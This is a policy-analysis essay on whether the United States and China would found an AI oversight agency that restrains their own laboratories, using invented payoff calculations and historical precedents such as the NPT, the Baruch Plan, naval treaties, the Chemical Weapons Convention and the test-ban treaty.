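Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sponsor gains 5 from limits on third parties and 4 from its rival's restraint. It loses 6 from its own restraint, and running the agency costs 1. The sponsor can choose an agency that limits only third parties, or a full agency that also limits the two sponsors. The last column shows the results if the sponsor loses only 3 from its own restraint.

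| | Third parties only | Full agency, own restraint costs 6 | Full agency, own restraint costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on third parties | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Rival's restraint | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| Own restraint | 0 | −6 | −3 |
| Running the agency | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 5 |

When its own restraint costs 6, the sponsor would still found an agency, but it would exempt itself. When the cost is 3, it does better under the full agency. The 5 and the 1 are the same in every column, so they drop out of the choice between the two agencies. Write R for the value of the rival's restraint and C for the cost of one's own:

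(5 + R − C − 1) − (5 − 1) = R − C

A leading power gains by binding itself only when its rival's restraint is worth more to it than its own freedom. A government terrified of what criminals or small states might do with AI has a strong reason to found an agency, but no extra reason to let that agency limit American or Chinese laboratories. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other states while keeping their own.

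Each sponsor has to gain more from the other's restraint than it loses from its own. If China loses 3 from restraint and the United States loses 6, and each gains 4 from the other's restraint, China would want the full agency but the United States would refuse it.

The calculation assumes that third parties obey equally well whether or not the sponsors are bound. Ikenberry's argument gives reason to doubt this, since weaker states may resist rules that the strong have written for everyone but themselves. If exempting the sponsors cuts the value of third-party limits from 5 to 2, the third-party agency is worth only 1, while the full agency is worth 2 even when the sponsor's own restraint costs 6. The rule then becomes that R plus the value of the extra third-party obedience must exceed C.

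It also assumes that the rival keeps its word. In the version where restraint lowers a sponsor's payoff by 3, a sponsor that secretly continues training while its rival complies gets 8, because it benefits from the rival's restraint without restraining itself. The sponsor that complies while its rival cheats gets 1. If both cheat, each gets 4, no more than it would have had from the third-party agency.

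A sponsor that complies has an expected payoff of 1 + 4p, where p is the probability it assigns to its rival complying. This exceeds 4 only if p is above three quarters. Inspectors who would probably catch a hidden training run can raise p that far, which is a numerical version of Keohane's point about information. If restraint reduces the sponsor's payoff by 6, complying is not worthwhile even when the sponsor is certain its rival will comply.

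The informal control Stone describes helps a lone hegemon much more than it helps two rivals. Suppose quietly escaping the worst rulings halves what a sponsor loses by being restrained, from 6 to 3. If only that sponsor can escape, the full agency is worth 5 to it. If its rival can escape too, the rival's restraint might be worth only 2 to the sponsor, and the full agency's value to it drops to 3, less than the value of the third-party agency.

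Mearsheimer's worry can prevent a deal that benefits both sides. If restraint reduces the payoff by 3 for the United States and only 1 for China, the full agency is worth 5 to the United States and 7 to China. Both do better than the 4 each would get from the third-party agency. An American president who cared most about staying level with China might still prefer the third-party agency.

### Assurance, accidents and keeping a lead

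The most direct reason for a power to bind itself is assurance about its rival, because that is what R measures. Washington might want to be sure that DeepSeek is not training a model that could disable American power stations, and Beijing might have the same worry about OpenAI. A government that believes it is well ahead will probably see little value in the other's restraint and regard its own as a large sacrifice. It may still accept mutual inspection without limits on training, which would mean giving up some secrecy but leave it free to build.

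Accidents affect the calculation in several ways. An accident at a Chinese laboratory that spreads to American hospitals makes China's restraint more valuable to Washington and so raises R. An accident caused by a company in a third country raises only the value of limits on third parties, and gives neither sponsor a reason to limit itself.

Accidents at home lower C. A government that fears its own companies' systems loses less by slowing them down, because it also avoids some disasters. An event like the Hugging Face incident could lower Washington's C from 6 to 3. A government can deal with such a danger through its own laws, as Washington did with its June order to Anthropic, but an agency helps if the government wants to slow its companies down and fears its rival would carry on.

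Preserving a lead is much harder to turn into a joint project. The United States might accept a cap on training runs if its companies could keep their larger stock of chips and continue running their existing models. Washington might lose 3 and Beijing 6, because the cap would keep China behind. If each values the other's restraint at 4, moving from the third-party agency to the full one leaves Washington 1 better off and Beijing 2 worse off. Washington could not compensate Beijing for its loss and still gain.

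If Washington lost only 1 from the cap, it would gain 3 from the full agency. It could then give Beijing something worth a little more than 2 and still benefit. Access to advanced chips is an obvious candidate, but the more chips China received, the smaller the American lead would become.

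## What does the nuclear non-proliferation regime show?

The nuclear non-proliferation regime shows that two hostile superpowers can create an institution together and enforce its rules for decades, as long as most of the restrictions fall on other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the NPT a few years after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led them to war, and 191 states now belong to it. IAEA inspectors concentrate on the members without nuclear weapons and check very little in the countries that have them.

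### Why the superpowers stopped arming their friends

In the 1950s both superpowers helped some of their allies move towards nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union gave China technical help with building a bomb until 1959. The United States began to share nuclear technology within NATO after the crises of 1956 and 1957 shook the alliance. President Dwight Eisenhower thought the further spread of nuclear weapons was inevitable, according to evidence that the political scientist Andrew Coe discusses in a roundtable (Saunders et al., 2019).

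Sharing nuclear weapons with allies turned out to be risky. A congressional committee that inspected American bases in Europe in 1960 found that US control over its own weapons there had become dangerously weak, as the historian Leopoldo Nuti recounts in his contribution to Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of scholarly reviews. American intelligence officials at the time expected 10 to 15 nuclear powers by the mid-1970s. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2021) lists West Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Australia among the likely candidates, and most of them were American allies.

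France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and neither became easier to manage. France took its forces out of NATO's integrated command in 1966, and China was quarrelling openly with Moscow even before its test.

Each superpower also had to consider how the other would respond. President John F. Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for help with nuclear weapons. Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that if one superpower armed its allies, its rival would respond by arming its own. Neither would gain much advantage overall, and both would lose influence over allies that could now defend themselves.

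A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the superpowers needed a joint policy. Suppose each superpower gains 3 when its friend gets the bomb, loses 3 when its rival's friend gets it, and loses 1 for each friend it arms because it then has less influence over that friend.

| Payoff to one superpower | Rival refuses to arm its friend | Rival arms its friend |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses to arm its own friend | 0 | −3 |
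| It arms its own friend | +2 | −1 |

Each superpower gains 2 more by arming its friend than by refusing, whatever its rival does. But if both arm their friends, each ends up with −1, when both could have had 0 by refusing. An agreement to refuse is also fairly easy to keep, because a new nuclear power usually reveals itself by testing a weapon. A superpower that cheated would keep its gain of 2 only until its rival armed someone in return.

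### How two rivals wrote one treaty

Ireland and other states had been calling for a treaty since the 1950s, but the superpowers took longer to work out where their interests lay, as Gibbons (2021) explains. Their main dispute was about West Germany. Washington was trying to set up a Multilateral Force, a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by sailors from several allied countries. Moscow would not accept anything that brought West Germans closer to a bomb.

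In *Working with the Adversary*, McDonnell (2023) treats the settlement of this dispute between 1964 and 1966 as the agreement that made the treaty possible. The two governments denied West Germany an independent nuclear capability but preserved the existing arrangements in Europe, so American weapons already on allied soil could stay there under American control. NATO replaced the planned fleet with a Nuclear Planning Group, where members could discuss nuclear policy without owning the weapons.

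The formal negotiations took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which the United States and the Soviet Union had chaired jointly since 1962. Each proposed its own draft treaty in 1965. On 24 August 1967 they submitted separate but identical drafts, which left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed how the IAEA would work with Euratom, which already inspected civil nuclear plants in West Germany and its neighbours. They added the article in January 1968, and the treaty opened for signature on 1 July.

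The joint chairmanship let the superpowers settle the difficult points in private and then present the other delegations with a finished text. Those delegations still won some changes. The August drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, but states without nuclear weapons pressed for a binding article and got one.

The main bargain is in the first six articles:

| Article | States with nuclear weapons | Other members |
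|---|---|---|
| I | Must not transfer the weapons or help others to make them | |
| II | | Must not make or acquire the weapons |
| III | Must attach safeguards to nuclear exports | Must accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material, and attach them to exports |
| IV | Should help others to use nuclear energy peacefully | Keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy |
| V | Must share any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions | May receive those benefits |
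| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on disarmament | Must do the same |

Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which covers peaceful nuclear explosions, is obsolete because nobody now uses them, but the other articles still apply. *The Nuclear Club*, a history of the treaty, describes how the treaty limited recognised nuclear-weapon status to states that had tested a weapon before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. France and China did not join until 1992, so for more than two decades they had this status under a treaty they had not signed.

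McDonnell compares the settlement over NATO with two other American attempts at nuclear cooperation. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed that each superpower let the other fly over its territory, and the Soviets refused within two weeks. A pause in nuclear testing lasted from 1958 until Moscow resumed tests in 1961. He concludes from these cases that great powers are more likely to cooperate on nuclear risks when they are not worried about relative gains, think in decades, and could not easily hide cheating. Three cases cannot prove much, but the success mainly limited other countries, while the two failures would have exposed or limited the superpowers themselves.

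### A cartel with many willing members

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines the two usual explanations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in a game-theoretic model. One is that the treaty is a grand bargain, in which most states gave up the bomb in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. The other is that it is a cartel, in which the superpowers forced an unfair arrangement on everyone else.

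On this account, most states would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers than in one where they and all their neighbours have the bomb. They will comply if they expect their neighbours to. A few states want the bomb regardless, and if they got it, some of the willing members would change their minds. The superpowers therefore coerce those few states. They can do this only because most other states need no coercion, and those other states stay willing partly because they expect the superpowers to deal with violators.

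The two superpowers had to work together because a state under pressure from one could otherwise turn to the other. For example, if Washington threatened to cut off aid to an ally with a secret weapons programme, and Moscow then offered that state aid and protection, Washington would lose an ally without stopping the programme. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement "collusion" because the superpowers reached it privately, sometimes disguised it, and cooperated at the expense of particular states.

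They document this behaviour in the treaty's negotiation and enforcement, and test the theory using data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the treaty. They report that the data support their predictions. As Nuti summarises the evidence, the superpowers colluded in responding to suspicious nuclear activity, pressed other states to accept the regime, and avoided helping or reassuring states that wanted the bomb. In his later review, Coe adds that after the mid-1960s the United States opposed proliferation to every state, including some that never pursued a weapon but seemed interested in one or able to build one.

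This is fairly good evidence that the superpowers disliked proliferation even among friends, but weaker evidence about how well they stopped it. Coe and Vaynman conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation, but they infer this from their theory. Nobody can observe how many states would have built bombs without the treaty. South Korea, for instance, might have gone ahead, or the presence of American troops might have been enough to dissuade it.

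Opposing a nuclear programme can also mean very little in practice. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, said at the time that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but "we will now set that aside for the time being", and Pakistan went on to build a bomb.

### Was it really about proliferation?

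Nuti thinks Coe and Vaynman overemphasise difficult allies. In his view, the more important change was strategic parity. While the Soviet Union could barely reach American cities, the United States could place missiles in allied countries, and even give those allies some control over them, at little risk to itself. Once Soviet missiles could hit the United States, a war that an ally started might destroy Chicago. The crises over Berlin and Cuba made the danger vivid to both governments, and they wanted to stabilise Europe before another crisis.

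Moscow's most urgent concern was West Germany. Nuti cites a Soviet diplomat at the UN who said, "The treaty is directed against the FRG" (West Germany). The diplomat thought that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but that a West German one could bring a third world war. When India tested a device in 1974, the Soviet Union refrained from criticising it. West Germany had signed the treaty by then, and a nuclear India might be a useful counterweight to China.

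India's case is hard to reconcile with a theory that the superpowers consistently colluded. It fits better with Nuti's claim that both pursued non-proliferation only when it didn't conflict with a more urgent priority.

Nicholas Miller, whose book *Stopping the Bomb* is the subject of the roundtable, gives a third explanation. He argues that China's test in 1964 convinced American officials that one new nuclear power would lead to others, so they could no longer make exceptions for friendly states. Coe replies that the United States later stopped most states from following China, Israel and India, which suggests that this effect was modest. He also points out that Kennedy had begun to discourage allies from building bombs in 1961, after France's test but three years before China's.

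Gavin (2015) argues more broadly in *Strategies of Inhibition* that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has been a third pillar of American grand strategy, alongside containing the Soviet Union and promoting open economies and political systems. The measures ranged from treaties and sanctions to promises to defend allies. The Rising Powers Initiative reproduces his claim that Washington applied them to both allies and adversaries, to protect itself from nuclear attack and keep its freedom of action. Any benefit to the rest of the world was welcome but secondary.

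Gavin is persuasive about the motive, but he probably makes the policy look steadier than it was. Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian of the IAEA, notes in the same forum as Nuti that the Johnson administration claimed every government since 1945 had opposed the spread of nuclear weapons. The claim left out Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civil nuclear technology, which many people think helped the weapons spread.

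These explanations overlap, and an American official in 1966 could have held all of them, but they have different implications for AI. If Coe and Vaynman are right, Washington and Beijing might first need some bad experiences with well-armed allies. The United States is organising AI supply chains with its partners, and Chinese developers are publishing model weights. Both look more like the nuclear sharing of the 1950s than the restraint of the 1960s. If Nuti is right, the two governments would need to feel roughly equally vulnerable and to share a fear as specific as that of a West German bomb, which has no obvious equivalent yet.

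### What the sponsors gave up

The superpowers did accept one real restriction, Article I. Washington abandoned the NATO fleet, and Moscow gave up the option of supplying nuclear weapons to its allies. In terms of the earlier calculation, each valued its rival's restraint more than the freedom it lost. But neither had to let inspectors into a weapons laboratory or give up any of its own warheads.

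Article VI was a promise to negotiate, with no deadline or means of enforcement. The combined American and Soviet arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s. Later agreements cut them substantially, but New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, has expired. An equivalent article in an AI treaty might commit the American and Chinese governments to discuss slowing down "in good faith", while OpenAI and DeepSeek could go on training larger models for decades.

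The treaty gives the IAEA no right to inspect anything in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. During the negotiations, West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries complained that inspections would burden their nuclear companies and might expose commercial secrets, while their American competitors would face neither problem. President Lyndon Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to open American nuclear facilities to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance. Britain quickly made a similar offer. France, the Soviet Union and China eventually followed, and the five resulting "voluntary-offer" agreements took effect between 1978 and 1989.

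Under these agreements, the government decides which facilities are eligible, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. It may choose none. The American list has included more than 200 facilities, but inspectors have usually worked at only a few at a time. In recent years they have covered a total of roughly a dozen facilities across all five countries, compared with well over a thousand in other countries. The IAEA has good reason to spend its money elsewhere, because inspectors learn very little about a country with thousands of warheads by confirming that one of its power stations is not supplying a bomb programme.

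An AI agency could easily end up with the same arrangement. The United States might offer inspectors a university's computing cluster and a few commercial data centres, but exclude Colossus 2 on national security grounds. China could make a similar offer that excludes Horinger. Both could then truthfully say that they had opened sites to inspection.

Money was a small part of what the sponsors contributed. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. China probably pays, or soon will pay, a little under a fifth, because the IAEA bases its charges on the UN's scale of contributions, in which China's share rose from about 15% to 20% in 2025. The two likely sponsors of an AI agency therefore already pay for a large part of nuclear inspections, most of which take place in other countries.

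The larger expense for the United States was protecting its allies. In *Friendly Proliferation*, Chevreuil (2026) describes a long-standing exchange in which the United States extends its nuclear deterrent to partners, and they explicitly renounce nuclear weapons. Without that protection, West Germany and Japan would have had much stronger reasons to refuse the treaty. The United States had many other reasons to defend these countries, so it is hard to say how much of the expense was for non-proliferation.

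### How Washington made the treaty permanent

In the 1960s, the superpowers wanted a treaty of unlimited duration, but other states would agree to only 25 years, followed by a conference to decide on an extension. At that conference, held in New York in 1995, many governments wanted firmer commitments to disarm in return for extending the treaty.

Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025), in *A subtle call to greatness*, argue that the United States outmanoeuvred most of the world's states to win an unconditional, indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. They describe arm-twisting and divide-and-rule tactics by Washington and several allies. During the Cold War, a reluctant state could threaten to move closer to the other superpower, but by 1995 there was no other superpower. They think this explains how the United States got alone what it and the Soviet Union together had failed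 to get in the original negotiations.

They also doubt that Washington acted mainly for the common good. If it had, it could easily have won support by recommitting to disarmament. They think it wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading because each new nuclear state would reduce its power over others.

Alongside the extension, the conference gave the majority a set of disarmament principles, a stronger process for reviewing the treaty every five years, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The extension was not conditional on any of these, so the majority had little leverage when progress was slow. They had more leverage while the treaty still had an expiry date.

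Craig and colleagues reject the view that non-proliferation is best enforced in a world with two superpowers. This usefully corrects Coe and Vaynman, because two sponsors can police a regime well only while they keep colluding. When they stop cooperating, a holdout can play one against the other. Kazakhstan already belongs to both the American and Chinese AI groupings, and a state in that position could tell either sponsor that it preferred the other's terms.

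### After the 2026 review conference

The 2026 review conference, which ended on 22 May, produced no agreed document, and neither had those of 2015 and 2022. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three in a row had never failed before. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, an issue unresolved since 1995. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

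This time the dispute was mainly between the United States and Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards.

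The attacks give any state considering inspections reason to ask whether accepting them would protect it. Washington holds that Iran had denied the IAEA access and information and had enriched uranium far beyond civilian needs. Iran replies that a nuclear-armed sponsor of the treaty bombed a member without nuclear weapons. Even governments that don't take Iran's side can see that joining the regime did not protect Iran from the regime's strongest backer.

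Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the five recognised nuclear powers, which resisted serious discussion of disarmament. At the conference, China and Russia criticised American nuclear policy, and the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020. Despite these disputes, Flatoff and Kimball found that the five worked together to remove specific commitments about their own arsenals from the draft.

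The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports the cuts. The final version dropped or weakened criticism of larger and more modern arsenals, as well as the principle that a permanent treaty does not mean permanent possession of nuclear weapons. It also dropped an earlier reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, although Biden and Xi had affirmed that idea in Lima in 2024. It is not clear who wanted the reference removed, but the Lima statement evidently was not enough to keep it in a document for all the treaty's members.

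The five were much less united about enforcement. According to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, Russia and China used to support sanctions and negotiations against Iran and North Korea but now often obstruct them. Russia has bought weapons from both countries for its war in Ukraine, and China has become a major customer for Iranian oil. The United States contributed to the breakdown by leaving the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and bombing Iranian sites in June 2025. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict trouble with enforcement in these cases, since a determined state is much harder to coerce when a great power backs it.

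The US commitment to keeping its allies non-nuclear is also less certain than it was. Chevreuil dates the re-examination of that policy to Trump's first administration. If American protection looks unreliable, Japan and South Korea have more reason to consider acquiring their own nuclear weapons.

The treaty still has legal force. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, fewer than American officials once expected there to be by the mid-1970s. The American delegate said the review conferences might no longer be relevant, but the Chinese delegate called the treaty the cornerstone of non-proliferation, and the members plan to meet again in 2031. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) describes strong verbal support for the treaty but weak follow-through.

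### What the case supports

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is good evidence that Washington and Beijing could sponsor limits on third parties without trusting each other much. The United States and the Soviet Union sponsored the treaty while they were aiming missiles at each other's cities. The treaty has also remained in force for more than 30 years since the Soviet Union collapsed, which suggests that a US-Chinese arrangement could outlast the conditions that produced it.

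The non-proliferation regime gives little support to the idea that the United States or China would obey an inspector at home. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up arming their allies with nuclear weapons, which they had come to regard as a bad idea, and kept their own arsenals, which they valued most. No IAEA official has ever had the power to order an American or Chinese weapons programme to stop, so there has been no test of whether either government would obey.

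Exempting the sponsors would also leave a much bigger gap in AI than it did with nuclear weapons. In the 1960s the superpowers wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and a treaty could largely do that without limiting existing arsenals. American and Chinese companies, however, already train nearly all frontier models. An agency that exempted both countries could stop a dangerous model from being built in a third country, but it would have no authority over one built by OpenAI or DeepSeek.

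## Have great powers ever sponsored inspection of themselves?

Great powers have sponsored inspection of themselves at least twice. The United States and Russia let international inspectors watch them destroy their chemical weapons, and under a later treaty, New START, they let each other's inspectors count nuclear warheads. But both countries had largely stopped wanting the chemical weapons, and New START had no agency that could rule against either of them. A bolder American plan, proposed in 1946, would have put atomic energy under an international owner, but it failed within six months.

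### Washington, 1922: limits without an agency

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, half of them still under construction. He then listed the British and Japanese ships he thought should be scrapped too. Five governments signed the Washington Naval Treaty the following February. It allowed the United States and Britain equal tonnages of capital ships (the largest warships), limited Japan to 60% of that and France and Italy to about a third each, and stopped most construction of new capital ships for ten years.

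The United States had the money and shipyards to outbuild everyone, so Hughes was giving up a lead it could probably have had by the end of the decade. But Congress was reluctant to pay for that lead, and he got a limit on Japan in return. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so he knew Japan would settle for 60% while it was still asking for 70%.

Nobody inspected shipyards under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Governments had to tell each other the size of each new ship, and naval attachés and spies checked those reports, which was feasible because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. Governments kept to the battleship limits fairly well. But the treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, so the navies competed in those until a second treaty limited them in 1930. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers were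 also heavier than their governments admitted. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and left the treaty two years later.

Washington and Beijing could cap the size of AI data centres in much the same way, using satellites instead of attachés to check compliance. Both would then have a reason to build many sites just under the cap.

### The Baruch Plan: an international owner for the atom

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. State Department consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspection alone could not stop other countries from building them. Plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector would have to guess how the owner meant to use them. The consultants' Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. *International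 Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the plan would have spread these plants across several countries so that no state would have far more than the others if the system broke down.

President Harry Truman gave the job of presenting an American plan to Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked. Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private companies, but he kept the main idea. His speech of 14 June 1946 to a United Nations commission, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an authority with four main powers:

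- It would own or manage all atomic activity that could threaten world security.
- It would license and inspect all other atomic activity.
- It alone could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognise a secret bomb project.
- It would promote peaceful uses and supply material for them.

This would have made the inspectors' work much simpler. If the authority alone could legally enrich uranium, any enrichment plant it did not control would have been a violation, whatever the owner said it was for.

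Baruch also wanted swift punishment for violators. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against itself, but Baruch insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The audience responded warmly, but Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic".

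The more serious difficulty was the order of events. The United States would stop making bombs, and dispose of those it had, only once the whole system was working. But one of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its deposits early. The United States could then withdraw having given up very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

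Rough, invented numbers show how the Soviet Union might have seen it. If revealing its deposits costs it 4, and it gains 6 when the Americans finally give up their bombs, joining pays only if

6p > 4

where p is the chance that the Americans see the plan through. It would need to put that chance above two thirds. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made a similar point to Truman that July. He said that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the state of its research and its uranium supplies, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

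### What the Soviet Union objected to

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. Every country would destroy its atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. That order suited Moscow just as Baruch's suited Washington, because the Americans would have disarmed before anyone had built a system to check on the Soviet Union.

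The Soviet objections to Baruch's plan were reasonable in themselves. *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. D. V. Skobeltsyn, a Soviet physicist who advised the delegation, expected that an international authority would in practice be an American one, and the United States and its friends did have a majority at the UN. Inspections would also have revealed the locations of Soviet atomic plants, which American bombers could then have targeted.

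But Stalin, who had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima, might have rejected any version of the plan. The Soviet papers in UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Americans were not much more sincere. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda.

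In December, ten members of the commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 atomic and hydrogen bombs by 1959.

### What Zaidi and Dafoe conclude

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Baruch's vanity did some harm, since he did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. So did his fixation on the veto, even though the other great powers could go to war against one that broke the treaty with or without a vote. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a wiser negotiator would have succeeded.

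They put more weight on the two governments' interests. American officials believed that the bomb gave them diplomatic leverage and made up for a small army in Europe. They also expected to keep their monopoly for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared American and Soviet industry to an automobile and an oxcart. Most officials looked no more than a decade ahead, so a future arms race did not frighten them much. Any monitoring open enough to reassure one side would also have dangerously exposed the other.

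Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only in a very different world, such as one where the United States and the Soviet Union had equal nuclear and conventional forces, or where Stalin had died in 1945. They admit that this is a single case, and that they know far more about the American side than the Soviet one.

Some find the Baruch Plan encouraging because a proposal that would normally have sounded naive became the official policy of the United States, then the only country with the bomb. But US support was weak, since Baruch and his team wanted a deal only if the United States made no substantial compromise. A US president who endorses an AI agency may likewise be endorsing a version in which China accepts constraints first.

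The United States and China are closer to equality in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons in 1946, which removes one of the obstacles. The order of steps would still cause trouble, because an AI agency would probably start with a register of chips, and China would have to declare its smuggled chips while OpenAI went on training.

### Chemical weapons: the largest possessors let inspectors in

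The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent and the United States about 28,000, by far the largest stocks in the world. The convention's inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, watched both countries destroy them. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Both missed the final deadline of 2012, and the other members responded with little more than a demand for extra reports.

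This is the best example of self-binding among the five cases. Two rivals admitted foreign officials to military sites and got rid of a whole class of weapon. The inspectors also visit private chemical plants, and an AI agency would need roughly the same kind of access to company data centres.

The convention's text goes further, allowing any member to demand a challenge inspection, at short notice, of any site in another member's territory. The inspected member has no right to refuse. Congress withdrew much of this commitment in the law that implements the convention, part of govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. The president may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. If a site's owner withholds consent to a challenge inspection, the government must first show a judge probable cause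 for a criminal search warrant.

Other, smaller provisions also restrict inspections. According to the texts on govinfo, the government may agree with the OPCW on how inspectors will work at a particular plant, but the agreement may not limit the owner's right to withhold consent. The president can also object to an individual inspector, and no court may review the objection. Congress separately barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. However, wilfully obstructing an authorised inspection is illegal, so a company cannot lawfully lock out inspectors who arrive with a warrant.

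It is unclear how much the president's exemption matters, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Still, the United States sponsored an inspectorate with a right to go anywhere and then gave its own president the power to refuse inspections.

Russia's record suggests that a state's declared stocks may not account for all its chemical weapons. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath 2026) reprints a letter from chemical weapons experts that cites almost 14,000 reported incidents of Russian chemical use against Ukraine since 2022. The United States and several European governments have accused Russia of using riot control agents and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors were still finding weapons in 2026 that its former government had never declared.

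### The largest payer stops paying

The United States is the OPCW's biggest contributor. It voted for the 2026 budget, and its share was about €17 million, a fifth of the total. By October it had paid only 20% of that share, according to an expert quoted in The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). In November the organisation's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of the year's money was missing and that the €8 million reserve was gone. She planned to pause operations in December, including deployments to Syria.

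No ruling against the United States seems to have caused the cuts. Erath thinks Washington's general scepticism about international organisations extended to the OPCW. Stricker (2026) notes in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department itself had said that two agencies facing cuts directly advanced American security.

€17 million is a trivial sum for the American government. The arrears suggest that low cost does not secure an inspectorate's funding, because a sponsor can stop paying for reasons unrelated to the inspectors' work. An AI agency would need a large reserve, or other members willing to cover a missed payment.

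### The test ban: paying without ratifying

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists nine that have not. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and the US Senate voted against the treaty in 1999. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

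A preparatory organisation, the CTBTO, has nevertheless built a worldwide network of stations to detect nuclear explosions, and the United States and China both help pay for it. Like the IAEA, the CTBTO bases its charges on the UN's scale of contributions. The two countries together owe 42% of the UN's regular budget, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026), so they probably owe about two fifths of the CTBTO's budget as well. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that some members, which it does not name, are behind with their payments, and that there is European concern about a budget that does not grow with inflation.

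In return for helping to fund monitoring under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the United States and China get data on other countries, including data on all six North Korean nuclear tests. By not ratifying the treaty, they also avoid its on-site inspections, which cannot begin until it is in force. Until then, the inspectors can only practise. Namibia has agreed to host an exercise for them in late 2026.

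The network can detect nuclear tests by its own sponsors, since a seismic wave from China's test site at Lop Nur reaches Kazakhstan whether or not Beijing approves. In February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, replied the same day that its system had detected nothing consistent with a test on that date (Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*). He added that the network reliably detects explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, so a smaller test could go undetected.

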